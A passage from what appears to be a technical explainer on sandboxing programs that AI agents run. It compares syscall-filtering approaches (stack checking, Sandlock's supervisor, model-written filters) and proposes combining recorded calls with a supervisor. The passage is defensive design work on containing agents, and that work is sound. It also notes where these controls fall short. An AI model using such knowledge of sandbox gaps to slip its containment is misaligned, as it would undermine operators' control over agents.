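| Checking the stack | Yes, if the static analysis missed the call or the path to it | The whole static list, through normal library functions | Partly, because the rule for pointer calls needs no earlier runs |
| Sandlock's supervisor | Yes, if the operator's rules are too strict | Most calls outside the refused and supervised groups | Yes |
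| A filter written by a model | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but with little evidence of reliability |

A sandbox could get the missing evidence by running the new program in a disposable copy of the environment, recording its system calls, and then running it again in the real environment with only those calls permitted. But if the copy is safe enough for unknown code, the sandbox may as well keep the results of the first run and skip the second. Sandlock already allows this for programs that only need to read and write files, because it captures their file changes.

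Evidence from earlier runs builds up for programs that agents use all the time. For these programs, a sandbox could permit calls that earlier runs had recorded, send calls found only by static analysis to a supervisor, and refuse all others. A rare but legitimate call would then cause a short delay instead of a failure.

For the average program that Zhan and colleagues tested, 14 calls would go through directly and about 73 would go to the supervisor. The supervisor would seldom have to act, because the programs rarely made a call that was missing from their recordings. Nobody seems to have built this combination for agents.
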